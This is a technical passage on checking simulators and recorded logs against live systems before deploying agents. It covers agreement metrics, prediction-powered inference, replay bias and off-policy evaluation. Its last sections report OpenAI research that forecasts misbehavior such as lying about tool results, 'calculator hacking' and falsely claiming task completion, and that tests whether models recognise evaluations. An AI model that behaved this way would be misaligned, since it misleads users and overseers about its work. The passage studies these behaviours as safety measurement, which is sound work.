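A repaired simulator can match every past measurement and still mispredict how a new agent will perform. Suppose a database has only ever used a policy that rarely evicts dirty pages. A simulator that is wrong about how long those pages take to write to disk will reproduce the records almost perfectly, but it will mispredict the performance of a policy that evicts them often.

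In *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*, Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in simulators written by language models for uses such as manufacturing and loan applications. Their software, Vouch, checks whether a simulator's answer about a particular change is reliable enough to use. In one set of tests, it rejected 97.6% of the wrong answers while accepting 80.1% of all answers. A search could use a similar check to identify which candidates need a live trial.

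An AI model that repairs a simulator also has to decide which errors matter. In experiments by Hwang and colleagues on flawed simulators, two models given only the simulator's code, costs and configuration judged designs about as well as they did with all the evidence, or better. Adding either the simulator's predictions or its execution records made their judgment worse. These models chose between designs and did not repair anything, but the result suggests that a flawed simulator's output is a poor guide to its flaws. Measurements from the real system, like those that revealed the overhead of dirty pages, are more useful.

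### Live trials that guide the search

Live trials that guide a search can't also serve as an independent test of its result, because the search keeps whatever did well in them. This applies to the transferability approach, adaptive randomization and simulator repair. Suppose five versions of a simulator produce five equally good policies. If each live measurement has a standard error of 2 points, the highest of the five will be about 2.3 points too high on average, which is another case of the optimizer's curse.

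An agent can win its trials by luck, and repairs to the simulator can also fit the conditions of those trials too closely. Cheng and colleagues evolved eviction policies on some of the TPC-H queries and used results from the real database to improve the simulator. Their final test measured real performance, but it used the full set of TPC-H queries, including those that had already influenced the policy during the search.

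Evolution and testing were more separate in the index search, because the candidates evolved only on TPC-DS and the final test included TPC-H. But TPC-H still influenced the search, since the mismatch between estimated cost and query time on TPC-H was part of the reason for changing the score. In a third search, for rules that rewrite queries, the researchers made two versions of each type of query with different values and kept one version out of the search. Testing on that version can reveal whether a policy is fitted to particular values, but not whether it is fitted to those types of query.

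Minimal simulation and static randomization don't need live trials during the search, so the first live trials of the finished agent are an independent test, as Jakobi's 60 maze trials were. But if the agent fails and the developer adjusts the noise and tries again, the earlier trials become part of the search.

A team that needs live trials to guide its search can reserve some for the end. With enough time for 20 trials, it might use 12 to improve the simulator and keep 8 to test the finished agent on workloads not used in the search. The search then has less information, but selection does not inflate the last 8 results.

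## How is agreement between the clone and the live system measured?

Live trials can also test the clone itself. A team runs several agents in both environments with the same tasks, starting states, time limits and rules for success, then compares the two sets of scores. Because these conditions match, any difference in scores comes from the environments or from chance. To validate a database simulator, for example, an engineer could run ten eviction policies on the same queries and data in the simulator and in PostgreSQL.

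Each agent needs enough trials in both the clone and the live system, because noisy scores can make an accurate clone look inaccurate. *RoboWorld* (2026) compares eight robot-control policies in a simulator built from a neural network, and the simulator's agreement with real results improved as the number of trials rose.

### Three measures of agreement

The most common measure is the Pearson correlation, which shows how closely the scores follow a straight line. If agent i scores Sᵢ in the clone and Lᵢ in the live environment, and S̄ and L̄ are the averages over all agents, then

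r = Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)(Lᵢ − L̄) / √[Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)² × Σ (Lᵢ − L̄)²]

A Pearson correlation of 1 means the agents' paired scores fall exactly on a rising line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The Spearman rank correlation applies the same formula to the agents' ranks instead of their scores.

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a third measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), along with a robot simulator called SIMPLER. An agent's maximum rank violation is the largest live gap |Lᵢ − Lⱼ| between it and any other agent that the clone ranks in the wrong order relative to it, or zero if there are none. The MMRV is the average of these values over all agents, so lower is better.

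The table compares two imaginary clones.

| | Live | Clone 1 | Clone 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Agent B | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Agent C | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Pearson | | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Spearman | | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| MMRV | | 0.033 | 0.217 |

Clone 1 reverses only A and B, whose live scores differ by 0.05. The largest live score gap in a reversed pair is therefore 0.05 for A, 0.05 for B and 0 for C, for an average of 0.033. Clone 2 reverses A and B too, but it also puts C above A, even though C's live score is 0.30 lower. Its largest gaps are 0.30 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.30 for C, for an average of 0.217.

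Pearson correlation is unaffected by any error that is the same for every agent. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success rates for three robot policies were mostly 7 to 14 points too low, yet the correlations were 0.98 and 0.99 on the two tasks. Such an error matters only to someone who needs the success rate itself. Pearson correlation also falls below 1 when a clone ranks every agent correctly but its scores don't rise in a straight line with the live scores. And if the agents perform about equally well in the live environment, small random errors can change the correlation drastically.

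Spearman correlation ignores the size of the differences. A clone that reversed only B and C would have a Spearman correlation of 0.5, the same as Clone 1, although confusing those two agents is a much worse mistake. That clone's MMRV would be 0.167.

MMRV depends on the size of the gaps between the agents' live scores, but not on the size of the gaps between their simulated scores. A clone that scored the agents 0.90, 0.50 and 0.49 would have a perfect MMRV of zero, despite showing A ahead of B by 0.40 instead of 0.05. A low MMRV is easier to achieve when the agents are far apart, and *WebHarbor* ranked four web agents correctly, most of which were. MMRV also doesn't measure the loss from choosing a particular agent. Clone 1 and Clone 2 both select B, so a team using either one would lose 0.05.

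### How much a bad choice could cost

Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, calculates the largest loss that a choice could cause, given only the published agreement figure. With K agents, a correlation of r rules out nothing unless

1 − r² < 2.92 / K

A correlation of 0.9 therefore guarantees nothing once there are fifteen or more agents. Viola collected 51 correlations from eleven papers on robot evaluation, and none ruled out a loss of five percentage points or more. The highest, 0.995, allowed a loss of 14.4 points. RoboWorld's correlation of 0.989, with eight policies, allowed a loss of at least 26 points.

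MMRV gives a simpler guarantee. If each of K agents has one overall score and the clone has a single top agent, choosing that agent loses at most K/2 times the MMRV. For Clone 1, this limit is 1.5 × 0.033 = 0.05, exactly the loss from choosing B. With five agents, an MMRV of 0.02 guarantees a loss of at most five points, while a correlation would have to exceed 0.999 for the same guarantee.

These are worst cases, and a clone with small random errors would usually do far better, but large losses do occur. When Viola compared SIMPLER with a separate set of real trials, choosing the policy that scored highest in the simulator for each task lost 41.5 points per task compared with the best choices. Using the single policy with the best real average for every task would have lost only 25.5.

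Simulated and live results can also agree well across a group of agents but disagree about which of two agents is better. In one of SIMPLER's validations, using simulated results to choose among all six policies lost only 1.7 points per task. Using them to choose between two policies lost 14.2 points per task for the least favorable pairs. This matters because a search usually needs to compare two agents, the candidate and the incumbent.

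Papers often calculate one correlation across all agent-task pairs, which can be high simply because the same tasks are hard in both the clone and the live system. Calculating the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) within each task avoids this problem but can't show which agent has the best average over all tasks. Viola therefore recommends publishing the full tables of scores or, failing that, the MMRV and each agent's average in both environments.

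### Nine navigation models in a scanned room

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2020), an early robotics study, shows how a simulator can fail this kind of test and how much an adjustment can help. The researchers tested nine models that steer a small wheeled robot to a given point, all trained in a simulator called Habitat. They arranged cardboard obstacles in a room measuring 6.5 by 10 meters and made a 3D scan of it for the simulator. Each model attempted five routes three times in each of three obstacle arrangements, in both the room and its replica, for a total of 810 runs. The 405 runs on the robot took 40.5 hours, while the simulator could finish its 405 in under a minute.

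With the settings from a 2019 competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly all the models succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. On a second score, which also rewards short routes, the correlation was 0.603, and the simulator put 9 of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order.

One cause was that the simulated robot slid along a wall when it hit one, while the real robot stopped whenever it touched something. The route score also counted each slide as a straight line, even if that line passed through an obstacle, so a model could appear to take a route shorter than the shortest possible one.

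The researchers then tested the same nine models under 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination, with no sliding and no movement error, raised the correlation to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the route score, and reduced the number of misordered pairs to five. The MMRV, calculated from the published route scores, fell from about 0.11 to 0.04.

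The correlation of 0.844 probably overstates how well the adjusted simulator would predict how new models perform in real runs, because Kadian and colleagues chose the best of 22 settings using the same nine models and real runs that they then used to report the improvement. With only nine models, the correlation has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.41 to 0.97, and that interval doesn't account for their choosing the best setting.

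Turning off sliding made sense whatever it did to the correlation, because the real robot doesn't slide. Removing the movement error is harder to justify, since real robots do move imprecisely. The researchers suggest that their model of the error was wrong. Turning off sliding is therefore more likely than removing the error to help with new models. Choosing the settings with some of the models and measuring the correlation on the others would have been a fairer test.

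Despite the poor overall agreement, choosing the model with the highest route score in the original simulator would have meant choosing the best one on the robot. Its lead in that simulator was small, at 0.81 against 0.80 for each of the next two models, which did much worse than it on the robot. In the adjusted simulator, it led the runner-up by 0.06.

### Recent robot simulators

In 2026, several groups reported high agreement for newer simulators. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds a simulated scene from a video. Over seven tasks, its average correlation with real success rates was 0.911 and its MMRV was 0.018. Each task had only three or five policies, so a single unusual policy could change a task's correlation considerably.

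*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators using the same five robot policies, up to nine tabletop tasks and several kinds of disturbance, such as changed lighting or rearranged objects.

| Simulator | Spearman | Pearson | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.700 | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.128 |

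In its original validation, SIMPLER matched the look of the real scene and had correlations of 0.855 to 0.976 on three tasks. Its correlation is lower here, with newer policies and different tasks, which suggests that a simulator's agreement with the real system can vary with what is tested. The averages also combine very different results. VLA-Arena ranked the policies perfectly when the wording of the instructions changed, but its Spearman correlation was zero when the visual conditions changed. The real scores are also uncertain, because each comes from about 45 trials and has a standard error of up to 7 points.

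The researchers then gave each policy a small amount of training in REALM before testing it there. This raised the average Spearman correlation to 0.875 and halved the MMRV to 0.015. The best results came with 10 demonstrations per task. With 20, the simulator still ranked the policies reasonably well, but it was less accurate than with no training at showing which disturbances harmed them. The researchers think the policies had begun to overfit to the simulator. As in the navigation study, they used the same policies both to find the best amount of adjustment and to measure its benefit.

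### Correcting simulated scores with live trials

A few live trials can also correct a clone's scores. The method, called prediction-powered inference, combines many cheap predictions with a small number of trusted measurements. Suppose an agent attempts N tasks in the clone, and n other tasks in both the clone and the live environment. Let f be its simulated score on a task and Y its live score. The estimate of its live fitness is

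average of f over the N tasks + average of (Y − f) over the n paired tasks

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of 1,000 tasks run in the clone. On 50 further tasks run in both environments, it succeeds on 78% in the clone and 68% in the live system. The correction is −10 points, so the estimated live success rate is 70%. This method corrects the clone's average error whatever its cause, provided both sets of tasks are random samples from the same population.

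The variance of the estimate is

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

compared with Var(Y)/n for the live trials alone. With unlimited simulation, the first term disappears, and the method helps only if Var(Y − f) is smaller than Var(Y). When simulated and live scores are equally variable, this requires a correlation above 0.5. Otherwise, the correction adds more noise than the simulation removes.

A weighted version avoids this problem by multiplying every simulated score by a number λ. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) gives the general formula for the best λ, which is Cov(Y, f)/Var(f) when simulation is unlimited. The variance is then 1 − ρ² times that of the live trials alone, where ρ is the correlation between Y and f, so the same precision needs only that fraction of the live trials. The table assumes unlimited simulation and equal variances.

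| Correlation | Live trials needed, unweighted | Live trials needed, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 140% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 36% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 10% |

Here the correlation is between one agent's clone and live results across different tasks, whereas Kadian and colleagues measured it across different agents, using their average scores. A clone can accurately predict which tasks an agent will do well on but not which agents will do best overall, or the reverse.

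If simulation is limited, the smallest fraction of real data still needed is 1 − ρ² × N/(n + N), where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results, n is the number of paired samples, and N is the number of further simulations. *Sim2Val* (2025) applied a weighted correction to a self-driving system and reached a correlation of 0.995 on one measure. At that correlation, unlimited simulation would have cut the real driving data needed by about 99%. With 138 paired samples and 781 further simulations, the formula gives a cut of 84%. The study found that real driving alone would have needed 807 samples instead of 138, an actual cut of 83%.

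In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tried the unweighted method on a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them in a container or on a plate. They collected about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a photograph. Each test used 60 paired trials and hundreds of simulated trials with other objects. The table shows three cases.

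| Case | Correlation | Var(Y) | Var(Y − f) | Live trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one object | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| General policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| General policy, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

In the third case, the robot averaged 98% of the maximum score in reality and 93% in simulation. The simulator was fairly accurate on average, but it couldn't predict which few attempts would go wrong. The difference between real and simulated scores varied about twice as much as the real scores did, so adding simulation was no better than using the real trials alone.

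In the first two cases, the variances suggest possible savings of about 48% and 35%. The actual savings were smaller, probably in part because the researchers used cautious confidence intervals that remain valid for small samples. The additional simulated objects came from a different collection, and the general policy scored 77% on them, compared with 82% on the simulated versions of the real objects. If the new objects were harder, the method would underestimate the policy's real performance by about five points. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a robot benchmark that uses the same kind of estimate, avoids this risk by drawing its paired and simulation-only trials from the same set.

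### Estimating the gain over the incumbent

Prediction-powered inference can also estimate the candidate's gain over the incumbent. For each task, let d be the candidate's simulated score minus the incumbent's, and let D be the same difference in the live environment. The estimated gain is the average of d over many simulated tasks plus the average of D − d over the tasks run in both environments.

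If the candidate has exploited a flaw in the clone, d will be too high and the correction will lower the estimate. The live tasks must be ones that the search did not use.

Suppose the candidate leads by 6 points on 2,000 simulated tasks. On 100 paired tasks, it leads by 5 points in the clone and 2 in the live environment. The clone therefore overstates the lead by 3 points on the paired tasks, and the estimated live gain is 6 − 3 = 3 points. If the per-task differences in the two environments each have a standard deviation of 50 points and a correlation of 0.7, the standard error is about 4 points, compared with 5 for the live trials alone. A true gain of zero could easily produce this result. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gain, the team would need about 2,200 live pairs without simulation, or 1,100 with unlimited simulation and the best weight on the simulated results.

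*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a similar reduction. In its comparison of two separate groups, a correlation of 0.7 lowered the number of trusted measurements needed from 175 to 91 per group.

However, a clone may predict differences between agents' scores less well than it predicts the scores themselves. If some tasks are hard for every agent, each agent's simulated and live scores will be correlated even in a crude clone. Subtracting the incumbent's score removes most of the effect of difficulty, and the remaining correlation may be low. The team should therefore use the correlation between D and d to plan how many live trials to run.

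### A gain smaller than the simulator's error

In *AgentServeSim*, Rajib, Zheng and Lou (2026) used a simulator to evolve policies for a server that runs AI agents. An agent calls a language model, waits while a tool runs, and calls the model again. While it waits, the server can keep the agent's intermediate results in memory or discard them and recompute them later. A retention policy determines how long to keep them, and a scheduling policy determines which agent goes next. Fitness depended on the average time agents took to finish their jobs.

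| Policy | Original time | Evolved time | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | 2,534.3 s | 2,522.7 s | 0.5% |
| Scheduling | 2,619.4 s | 2,545.8 s | 2.8% |

All four times come from the simulator. The researchers compared it with a real server running vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, under 20 combinations of hardware, model, workload and load. The error in the average time was at most 5.5%. But every comparison used the same retention and scheduling policies, and neither evolved policy was among them. The validation therefore shows that the simulator predicts times well under one pair of policies, but not that it ranks policies correctly.

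The search used the same hardware, model and rate of new jobs as one of these comparisons, but with 30 jobs instead of 50. In that comparison, the simulator's average time was 5.2% too low. This error is larger than either gain, but it doesn't change the gains if it is the same percentage for the original and evolved policies. The 2.8% gain would disappear if the simulator's time were 5.2% too low for the original scheduling policy and 7.9% too low for the evolved one.

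The published tests don't show whether the errors differ that much. On this hardware, the simulator's error ranged from −5.2% to +4.5% as the load changed, so it can shift by several percentage points, at least between loads. The evolved scheduling policy also reduced the time by 2.3% at a much lower load, but that result too came from a simulation, and the search had used that load to score candidates.

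The retention result is weaker. Of the 48 candidates in that search, 40 had times within 0.5% of one another, because the retention deadline rarely affected what the server discarded. A gain of 0.5% is about as large as that spread, so a small error specific to one candidate could change which one came first.

The scheduling policies are designed to run unchanged in vLLM, so running the original and evolved versions there several times each on the same jobs would show whether the 2.8% gain is real. A similar run on the real server takes three to six hours on two GPUs.

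### Agents evolved against the clone

Even a good validation may not apply to evolved agents if the agents it tested never had a chance to exploit the clone. For example, the policies that Li and colleagues used to validate SIMPLER learned from real robot data, not in the simulator.

Three of the navigation study's nine models had trained with sliding on and six with it off. In the original simulator, route scores were on average 0.16 too high for the models trained with sliding and 0.08 too high for the others. With sliding turned off in the simulator, both groups' scores were about 0.05 too low. The models trained with sliding may have learned to rely on it, but the two groups also trained with different amounts of movement error, which could also explain the difference.

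Evolved finalists also usually have more similar live scores than the agents used to validate a clone. If the clone's errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, the correlation between clone and live scores will be about 0.96 among agents whose live scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Among finalists whose live scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, it will be about 0.32, even though the clone is no less accurate.

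Viola also proves that a 95% guarantee about choices that include a new agent can't always be informative unless the validation had at least 19 agents, even if the new agent is statistically similar to them. The robot validations in Viola's collection had at most eight policies per table. An evolved agent also isn't statistically similar to the validation agents, because the search selected it for a high score in the clone.

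A team can check whether simulated gains transfer to the live system by including agents from several stages of the search in its paired trials. Suppose the best agent's simulated success rate rises from 60% in the first generation to 80% in the fiftieth, while its live success rate rises from 57% to 68%. The simulated rate was 3 points too high in the first generation and 12 points too high in the fiftieth, so nearly half of the 20-point simulated gain did not transfer. A correlation measured only on agents from outside the search would not have revealed this.

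## What can recorded live traffic show before release?

Paired trials require a team to run new agents in the live environment. Testing on recorded traffic is safer because the recorded events have already happened under the incumbent. The simplest method is trace replay, which runs the new agent on those events. But the incumbent's actions influenced many of them, and a different agent would have changed what came next.

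### When replay works

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), a study of advertising on the search engine Bing, explains that replay gives the right answer only if the tester knows every step by which the agent's action affects the score. Image recognition meets this condition because a new classifier's answer doesn't change the old photo or its correct label.

Replaying recorded traffic can show a new cache eviction policy's hit rate, because the pages a query needs don't depend on which pages are in memory. Timing is less certain, because an application often waits for one page before it requests the next. A replay that uses the recorded times therefore sends requests at the pace the old policy allowed.

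Replay also works well for testing parts of the system other than the agent. *AgentReplay* (2026) describes a tool for comparing servers that run AI agents. It replays recorded agent sessions with the same text and tool delays, so every server configuration receives the same work. It can't compare two agents, because the agent makes no choices during the replay. If a new shopping agent clicked a link that the old one ignored, the recording wouldn't contain the next page.

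### A video-streaming example

Streaming sites divide a video into short chunks and offer each chunk in several qualities. Before each download, a program in the player chooses the quality. Better quality means a larger file, and the video stalls if the player runs out of downloaded video. Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022), in *CausalSim*, give a simplified formula for the player's supply of video, called the buffer:

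bₜ₊₁ = max(0, bₜ − sₜ/cₜ) + T

Here bₜ is the number of seconds of video in the buffer before chunk t, sₜ is the size of the chunk, cₜ is the network speed during the download, and T is the length of each chunk in seconds. A conventional simulator uses the recorded speed for cₜ, whatever quality the new program chooses.

But the recorded speed depends on the old program's choices, because a connection takes time to reach full speed. In the made-up example below, every download takes half a second to start and then runs at 4 megabits per second.

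| Quality | Size | Download time | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 megabits | 1.0 s | 2.0 megabits/s |
| High | 8 megabits | 2.5 s | 3.2 megabits/s |

If the old program always chose low quality, the recording shows a speed of 2 megabits per second. A replay would then predict that a high-quality chunk takes 4 seconds to download. With 3 seconds of video in the buffer, the replay would predict a one-second stall, although the real download would finish in time. This error penalizes only programs that choose higher quality, so it can make a search select the wrong program.

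Bartulovic, Jiang and colleagues warned of this kind of bias in *Biases in data-driven networking, and what to do about them* (2017). Alomar and colleagues found it in recordings from Puffer, a research site that streams video to the public and randomly assigns each session a program for choosing video quality. Random assignment should have given each program's viewers similar connections on average, but measured speeds differed between viewers assigned the programs BBA and BOLA2. When the researchers simulated BBA on BOLA2's recordings, the predicted buffer levels looked more like BOLA2's than BBA's.

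### How CausalSim corrects the recording

CausalSim, developed by Mohammad Alizadeh's group at MIT, treats the measured speed as the result of the program's action and hidden network conditions, such as the connection's capacity. It assumes that the program doesn't affect those conditions. To simulate a new program, it estimates the hidden conditions from the recording, then predicts the speed the new program's choice would have produced under those conditions.

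Random assignment makes the estimate possible. In the simplest case, the measured speed is a hidden network factor multiplied by a factor for the chosen quality. Suppose one random group of viewers always received low quality and averaged 2 megabits per second, while another always received high quality and averaged 3. The network factor has the same average in both groups, so high quality must raise the measured speed by half. A low-quality chunk that downloaded at 2.4 megabits per second would have downloaded at 3.6 in high quality.

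Real networks are more complicated, so CausalSim uses three neural networks. The first estimates the hidden conditions. The second uses that estimate to predict which program was running, and the third uses it to predict what happens next in the player. The first network is trained to produce estimates that make the third network accurate but don't help the second, since conditions that are independent of the program can't identify it.

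Alomar and colleagues tested CausalSim on more than 230,000 Puffer sessions across five programs. For each of three programs, they trained CausalSim on data from the other four and predicted the excluded program's stall rate, the share of time that its videos were paused.

| Simulator | Error in the predicted stall rate |
|---|---|
| CausalSim | 2–28% |
| Replay of measured speeds | 49–68% |
| Neural network without the correction | 29–187% |

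CausalSim still ranked two programs with similar stall rates in the wrong order, so it may not be accurate enough to choose between finalists that perform similarly.

The researchers had noticed that the program BOLA1 stalled 82% more than BBA, and suspected that its settings were the cause. They used CausalSim to test more than 150 versions of the two programs in two days, then ran one new version of BOLA1 on Puffer. Ordinary replay predicted that this version would stall 34% more than BBA. CausalSim predicted that BBA would stall 58% more than the new version, and on the live site BBA stalled 43% more.

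This is unusually direct evidence that a gain found in a corrected simulator can transfer to live traffic, but it comes from only one version. The live gain was also smaller than predicted. The optimizer's curse could explain the shortfall, but so could the changes in Puffer's users and their networks since the recordings.

CausalSim needs randomized recordings from several sufficiently different programs, and it fails if the new program alters the hidden conditions. Alomar and colleagues give the example of rules for routing internet traffic, which change the network path. Recorded disk times in PostgreSQL could have the same problem, because the operating system keeps its own copies of recently read pages, and a new eviction policy would change which pages it keeps.

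### Reweighting the log

Off-policy evaluation estimates a new agent's average score without simulating anything. It applies importance sampling to logged actions, giving more weight to those that the new agent is more likely to take than the old one was. If the log has n cases, the estimate is

V = (1/n) Σ rᵢ × π_new(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π_old(aᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is what the old agent saw in case i, aᵢ is the action it took and rᵢ is the resulting score. The ratio compares the two agents' probabilities of taking that action in that situation.

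Suppose a customer-service agent can either ask a question or answer at once, and the log contains 1,000 cases.

| Action | Old probability | New probability | Weight | Logged cases | Cases solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a question | 20% | 70% | 3.5 | 200 | 160 |
| Answer at once | 80% | 30% | 0.375 | 800 | 480 |

The old agent solved 64% of the cases. The estimate for the new one is (160 × 3.5 + 480 × 0.375) / 1,000, or 74%.

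Reweighting a log to evaluate a new agent works only if the old agent's choices were partly random. If the old agent never asked questions, the log can't show what happens when an agent asks one. If it asked only when a request was vague, the log shows how well questions work for vague requests but not for clear ones. PostgreSQL's default eviction policy makes no random choices, so reweighting its log can't evaluate a policy that would evict different pages.

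A team can add randomness deliberately, as *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* describes. Bing requires an ad to reach a minimum score before it appears in a prominent position. The researchers multiplied this minimum by a random number, usually between 0.52 and 1.74, and logged 22 million pages of search results over five weeks. From these logs, they estimated how a minimum about 18% lower would change the number of prominent ads, clicks and revenue. The estimates closely matched measurements from a separate set of live pages that used the lower minimum. The randomness slightly increased the number of prominent ads but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

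The estimates quickly became less certain outside the range the researchers had tried, where a few cases receive very large weights and can dominate the result. The study therefore drops cases above a maximum weight and calculates how much they could change the estimate. If they could change it a lot, the team needs to try a wider range of actions, not just collect a longer log.

### Why long sequences are difficult

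When an agent makes several decisions in a row, the weight for the whole sequence is the product of the ratios for each decision. These products soon become extremely uneven as the number of decisions grows. A common rule of thumb estimates how many cases from the new agent the logged cases are worth by dividing the number of logged cases by the average squared weight. In the customer-service example, 1,000 logged cases with one decision each are worth about 390 cases from the new agent. With ten such decisions per session, a million logged sessions are worth about 80 sessions from the new agent.

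*Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) avoids multiplying weights across many steps by instead weighting each state by how often the two agents reach it, but these frequencies are hard to estimate. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) combines reweighting with a model that predicts outcomes, so the weights only have to correct the model's errors. This can make the estimate much more precise.

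Language models are an especially hard case because every token in a reply is a separate choice. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that the ratios for whole sessions spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Ordinary reweighting tended to rank agents backward, with an average Spearman correlation of −0.61. Their simulator, trained on the same logs, averaged 0.82. However, most of the agents it ranked were copies of a few originals with different amounts of random action mixed in, which are probably easier to rank than the finalists of a search.

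*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) compared five language-model configurations on 4,961 prompts, using GPT-5's ratings rather than people's to determine the correct order. Reweighting old replies ordered only 38% to 47% of the pairs correctly, depending on the method, which is no better than guessing. The old model had rarely written the kinds of reply typical of the others, and reweighting cannot supply missing examples. Scoring fresh replies with a calibrated AI judge gave the correct order 94% of the time.

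*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) instead gives more weight to old replies that are similar in meaning to the new model's. This doesn't require token probabilities, which companies often don't disclose, but the log still has to contain similar replies. If a team can run the new model, having it answer the recorded requests is usually simpler.

### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

OpenAI published a method of this kind in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe these steps:

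1. Sample recent ChatGPT conversations at random, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Use AI models to look for new kinds of unwanted behavior and count the known kinds.
4. Treat the resulting rates as forecasts, and compare them with the rates in real conversations after release.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations, with identifying information removed, from four models in the GPT-5 series. They tracked 20 kinds of behavior, including hateful content and lying about tool results.

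In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For a behavior that occurred in 10 of 100,000 replies, that error would mean a forecast of 15 or about 7. Some errors were much larger. For GPT-5.4, the forecast for "calculator hacking", in which a model does arithmetic with a browser tool while acting as if it had searched the web, was 1.7 per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

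The forecasts were better at predicting whether a behavior would become more or less common. Across three releases, the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), while OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused bad replies before, did so in 7 (54%).

Three of the existing tests' six misses involved extremist content. No model had given a bad reply in that category of the tests, so they predicted no change. Without that category, Deployment Simulation gets 9 of 10 predictions right and the existing tests get 7 of 10. With the smaller changes included, the scores are 20 of 27 and 16 of 27. Deployment Simulation is still ahead, but by less than the main figures suggest.

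Deployment Simulation was also compared with a much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had. It was more accurate than this forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviors, and a preregistered test found no overall advantage. Among the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate for 8. But a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor for those behaviors, and nobody knows in advance which rates will change.

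To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own recorded conversations. Because the users' requests were the same, any difference from the model's real rates had to come from the simulated environment or from chance. The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering may help considerably.

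The simulated conversations were also hard to recognize as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of them as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests.

These forecasts were for finished models. If a search selected candidates for low forecast rates, the winner's forecast would be too low because of the optimizer's curse. Even a fresh sample of conversations wouldn't correct for the AI graders' mistakes.

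### Agents that use tools

Recorded conversations are less useful for testing an agent that edits files or sends network requests, because they contain only the results of the old agent's actions. Giving an unreleased agent access to the live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the tools. They took about 120,000 recorded coding sessions of OpenAI employees using GPT-5.4 and let GPT-5.5 take over for the last turn.

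They checked the simulation with a discriminator test. GPT-5.4 saw the beginning of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. A simulated ending wins if the model picks it, so a win rate near 50% means that the model can't tell them apart. With no extra help, the simulated endings won 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5% when the tool simulator had all of the following:

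- The original session, including the results of its tool calls and any failures
- A copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- A searchable database of tool calls and results from other sessions
- Read-only access to network services

A better judge might still find differences, particularly since the researchers refined the simulator against this judge over eight rounds while also trying to improve the judge. A realistic ending can also contain a wrong result. For example, if the simulator reports that a failing software test has passed, the agent may stop looking for the bug, and the session will still look normal.

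Misbehavior rates are another useful check. When GPT-5.4 repeated the last turn of its own sessions, this time with simulated tools, it misbehaved about as often as it had originally. Williams and colleagues don't report whether the forecasts for GPT-5.5 proved accurate. They note that the original session helps less when the new agent takes a very different path, which is also the basic weakness of trace replay.

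### Forecasts from public conversations

Researchers outside a company usually can't see its users' conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the chat experiment with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when using OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

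Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, added two more models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times as large for the behaviors most closely tied to agents' work, such as claiming to have finished a task. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations without tools, so it contains few situations where these behaviors could occur.

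### What the record leaves out

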